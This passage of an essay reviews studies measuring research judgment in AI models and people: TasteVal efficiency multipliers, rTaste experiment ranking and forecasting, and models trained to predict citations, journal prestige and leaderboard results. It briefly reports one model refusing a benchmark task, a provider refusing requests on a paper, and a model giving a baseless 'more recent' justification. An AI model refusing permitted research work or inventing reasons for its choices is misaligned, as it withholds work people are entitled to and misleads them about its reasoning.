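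Whoever has the lower final score counts as having needed all 40 hours to reach it. If that is the participant, and the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

Jaffe and Sherburn combine results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. An ordinary average would be about 2.1, which would make an erratic participant look twice as good as the expert.

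Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because results differ greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 attempted only seven of the eight and refused the other. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the results differed much less. Opus 5.5's final scores were only about 14% further above a naive solution than the best experts' scores. Small gains late in a run take a lot of computing, so a slightly better result can look like a large reduction in the computing needed. AI performance measured by final score has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

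Which measure is more useful depends on what is scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn price computing at $2.50 an hour, so the computing for a full run costs about $100. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary. Halving the computing would therefore save very little on a human project of this size, but it would matter a lot on one that used thousands of processors.

### What the strongest experts did

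The strongest experts measured run-to-run variation first, but Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely repeated an experiment. If a researcher tries ten changes that have no real effect, the best of them will seem to beat the original by about 1.5 standard deviations of that variation, on average. A researcher who has measured the variation can recognise a gain of that size as roughly what luck would produce.

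The experts also tended to change one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through. In the best human attempts, experts proposed about 49 experiments and cancelled about 5. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 and cancelled fewer than 2, yet got better results. So a high score doesn't require the experts' habits. Those habits may still have helped, but Jaffe and Sherburn found them by reading transcripts, which can't show how much difference each habit made.

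There is better evidence that thinking for longer helps, at least in AI models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. The model had the same knowledge at each level, so the improvement came from how it used that knowledge.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version in which the model could not sit idle during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. It then often predicted the result as a number, listed conditions for stopping the experiment early, and searched the literature more widely. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Researchers who advise people on taste recommend similar habits. To test them in people, researchers could run a trial in which a random half of the participants fill in a short form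 with their predictions and stopping conditions while each experiment runs.

The experts did improve at one modest part of research judgment during the task, which was specifying an experiment completely. The monitor that checked their descriptions made 69% fewer rejections per proposal in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Three quarters of its rejections were for missing details. The experts got this feedback very quickly and could correct the description and submit it again.

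### How much the experts differed

Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance but don't give individual scores. Those scores would still be weak evidence of any one person's skill, because each expert made only one attempt at one task. A good result could also come from luck or a task that suited them.

The 2.3 also depends on the choice of baseline. The human figure comes from the best of about three attempts per task, while each model's figure averages up to six. A typical expert's multiplier would therefore be below 1, and Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert would be larger than 2.3. Some of the best attempts were probably lucky, so the same experts might do less well a second time.

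Measuring one person reliably would be expensive. If a single attempt has a reliability of 0.3, reaching 0.8 would take about ten attempts by the Spearman–Brown formula. Experts worked for a median of 67 hours on each attempt, so ten would take about 670 hours and, at the average cost, more than $90,000.

A shorter test may be possible. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut off every run after 5 hours of computing, the ranking of AI models correlated at 0.94 with the ranking at 40 hours. However, the best model's multiplier was about 85 times GPT-4's, and even a crude test can rank models that different. Applicants for the same research job probably differ much less, so a short test might not rank them nearly as well.

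### Whether TasteVal tests more than optimisation

TasteVal participants try to improve a metric that someone else chose. A person could be good at this without having original ideas or knowing which metrics matter. The submissions give this objection some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 AI submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. Of the human submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part, so the experts could also do well without inventing anything.

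Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They attribute progress on their tasks mainly to "shallow and moderate optimization", and state that TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. The objection is weaker for tactical judgment, because a lot of experimental work consists of improving a known score efficiently. But in alignment the score is often in doubt, as it was for Anthropic's automated researchers.

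In another experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn told the model that four tasks had a hidden score but not how it worked, and removed the data the model would normally use to check its progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Both roughly halved, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant.

In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it thought would resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. Alignment researchers make a similar choice when they pick a proxy for real-world misalignment, which they can't measure directly. In these runs, unlike in most alignment research, the proxy could be checked afterwards against a true score.

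This version would make a good test for people, but so far only models have taken it. The experts who provided the human baseline knew the scoring rule, so it is unclear whether withholding it would have lowered their scores less than it lowered the models' scores.

### Running the experiments that rank last

Researchers normally don't learn how the experiments they decide against would have turned out. In *rTaste*, a separate AI agent attempted every proposed experiment, including those the proposer ranked last. Six AI models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. One model's provider refused its requests on one paper, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

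Before any of the five experiments ran, the model that proposed them set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Afterwards, three AI auditors checked the work and ranked the same experiments by research value.

The experiment that the model ranked first was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with the 20% expected from a random pick. But the experiment it had written down first was the favourite nearly as often, so the top-ranked experiment had an advantage of only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). The models tended to write down their most obvious idea first and then rank it highly, so the ranking may have added no information beyond the order in which they wrote the ideas.

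The proposer's forecasts were better than a simple base rate, with a Brier score of 0.192 against 0.240. However, a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five proposals. The proposer had searched the literature and often studied the code, but this gave it no measurable advantage in predicting the results.

The study also shows why the share of experiments that succeed is a poor measure of judgment: researchers can raise it by setting easier thresholds. For one paper, four sets included an experiment on the same question, and reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three of the proposers had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

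AI models supplied all the labels, and two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. The auditors' labels agreed moderately on research value but poorly on whether an experiment had followed its plan. In a check with ten deliberately damaged experiments, the auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that they detect serious errors, but it doesn't show that they can identify valuable research.

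The auditors also knew the results when they judged value, and they ranked experiments higher if the predicted event had occurred, mostly because the evidence was clearer. Both the auditors and the models that made the proposals favoured obvious follow-ups, so some of the 38% may reflect a preference that the models share. *rTaste* had no human participants, and human judges might have preferred different experiments.

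The same design would also work for testing people. By the formula used earlier for project choices, it would take about 44 sets of five experiments to show that someone with a true hit rate of 38% does better than the 20% expected from guessing. In the study, a set from a model working alone cost about $15 to propose and run, excluding audits, so 44 sets would cost under $700. Confirming a true advantage of 3 percentage points over a simple rule, such as taking the first idea, would require well over a thousand sets. Running that many is feasible for comparing AI models or large groups of trainees, but not for assessing an individual.

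### What papers, citations and journals reward

Using existing records takes fewer resources than running new experiments. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) trained models to predict the prestige of the journal in which a research idea had appeared. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* used results from public leaderboards, where the method with the higher score counts as better.

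| Record | What it rewards | Good work it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's papers (Zhong and colleagues) | Anticipating what other researchers will do | A promising direction that nobody takes |
| Citations (Tong and colleagues) | Work that many people soon use or mention | Work in a small field, or ahead of its time |
| Journal prestige (Gong and colleagues) | Questions that leading editors want to publish | Unusual work that editors turn down |
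| Leaderboard results (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*) | Methods that raise a benchmark score | Benefits that the benchmark doesn't measure |

All of these records leave out projects that people abandoned or couldn't publish. They differ in how much the judge can see. Tong and colleagues showed their models titles and abstracts, which usually describe the results, so the task is partly to recognise a finished paper that people will cite. Gong and colleagues removed the methods and results and left only the research question and its theoretical framing, so their task is closer to judging an idea before anyone has tested it.

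For their benchmark, Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents access to papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which were compared with papers from 2026. Human papers resemble one another only to a limited extent, so they used the similarity among human papers as the human level. The proposals reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They often shared a problem or motivation with a human paper, but seldom a concrete approach or research plan.

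A low score could mean that the AI agents had found good directions that people overlooked. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts rate proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings. This makes it less likely that the agents had found overlooked opportunities, but the experts didn't see the ideas carried out, and they may have shared the tastes of the people who wrote the 2026 papers.

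Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, often matched more human ideas than newer models did, which casts doubt on the measure. In machine-learning systems, with a method that let agents see one another's work, it scored 5.95%, compared with 2.32% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released 15 months later. The human level was 13.56%. Llama 4 Scout may have favored ideas closer to those human researchers choose, or its proposals may have been vague enough to match more papers.

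Citations have different problems. Tong and colleagues compared papers from the same field and period, which removes the most obvious unfairness. They acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. Measuring how quickly citations arrive would favour methods that others can reuse immediately even more. In alignment, a safety technique that also improved commercial products might be cited by people with no interest in safety. A careful negative result could hardly ever be cited even if it saved several teams a year of work.

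### What models have learned from these records

Training on these records helps models predict them. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 720,000 pairs of papers. Its accuracy on new pairs rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above that of the much larger GPT-5.4. On papers from 2025, after the training data ended, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%.

Tong and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the same paper when they reversed the order of the two papers. Guessing at random each time would score 25% under this rule, but always choosing the title that comes first alphabetically would score about 50%, because the answer would be the same in both orders. Part of the improvement from training may therefore come from learning to ignore the order, especially in weak models. One small model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and most of that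 gain must come from greater consistency.

The leaderboard study used the same strict scoring. Training on pairs of ideas with known results raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from about 25% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. Because 77% is well above what consistency alone could achieve, the trained model learned something about which methods work. It may partly have learned to favour newer ideas, because on the easiest questions most of the trained models were more accurate when the newer idea won.

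Gong and colleagues compared trained models with people. They took 120 research ideas from management journals, sorted the journals into four levels of prestige, and asked both which level each idea came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 11 leading AI models without special training, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, average | 31.7% |
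| 48 journal editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on past publications | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ideas on which the judges tied, so they cover fewer than 120. Seniority, confidence and familiarity with the topic didn't predict which people would be accurate. The editors hardly agreed on exact levels but agreed moderately on which ideas were better. The test counts an answer one level off as no better than one three levels off, so it probably understates what they knew.

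The trained models' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. Across all eight social sciences, the most confident tenth of their predictions averaged 94.6% accuracy. The management experts were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Gong and colleagues conclude that publication records contain a field's tacit standards, which no individual reviewer can fully express. The models may instead have learned which topics and phrases are typical of particular journals. Gong and colleagues argue against this because untrained models score close to chance, but an untrained model might not know which superficial features to look for either.

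When Gong and colleagues shortened the descriptions by removing much of the theoretical framing, their largest trained model's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had evidently relied on details of how the ideas were presented. The larger one had learned something that still worked on the shorter descriptions, though this could still have been a preference for certain topics.

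### How far the learned judgment transfers

Like people, these models improve most on tasks close to those they trained on. Tong and colleagues trained one model only on computer science papers. Its accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points in computer science and by 3.4 to 7.2 points in mathematics, physics and other fields. Gong and colleagues' largest management model scored 55.0% on management and averaged 37.9% on seven other social sciences. That average is above chance but far below the scores of models trained in those fields.

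The leaderboard models were trained only on language processing and did worse in other fields. On leaderboards from fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the main model's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7%, and the best alternative version reached 49.1%. A consistent but arbitrary rule would score about 50%, so these results are no evidence of skill in the new fields. GPT-5 scored 46.0% on the same questions, so they may have been harder. The models did better on Wen and colleagues' separate set of AI research ideas, where one version scored 67.5%.

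Standards also change over time. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on papers published after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, while the same kind of model trained on recent papers scored 58.3%. Its predictions also placed about 50% too many ideas in the top journals. Alignment changes faster than management research, so judgment learned from the field's past successes would probably go out of date sooner.

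The studies disagree about whether learning explicit reasons helps. Gong and colleagues trained one model to reason step by step before answering, and it scored 40.3%, far below the models trained to give only the answer. In the leaderboard study, reasoning also reduced accuracy on familiar subjects, from 77.1% to about 71%, but slightly improved it on unfamiliar ones. One version tended to give a baseless reason for its choice, calling an idea "more recent" even when the descriptions contained no dates.

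### Whether people could learn the same way

Results from the trained models show that research ideas contain usable clues about their later reception, and that even experienced editors miss many of them. People may still be able to learn those clues. Gong and colleagues' management model was trained on 4,479 ideas, each labeled with the correct answer. An editor may read as many submissions over a career, but learns what happened to only some of them, often after a long delay and without an easy way to compare them.

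People could receive the same training. At one minute per idea, 4,479 ideas would take about 75 hours, less than many fellows spend on a single project. A trial could randomly assign junior researchers to study the ideas with or without the answers, then test both groups on newer papers and on another field. A third group could also receive task information, such as a summary of the patterns.

The examples for tactical judgment in AI research could come from benchmarks such as TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn collected 1,173 experiments from their runs, each with a description, the results so far and the score that followed. They tested whether AI models could predict that score. The newest models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. People could practise on the same material, and a laboratory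 with good records could make a similar set from its own alignment experiments.

Citations and journal decisions are the only records of this size for strategic judgment. A student who learned to predict them perfectly would be good at getting published and noticed, but would also pick up the community's shared mistakes, as with ShadowBox's expert panels.
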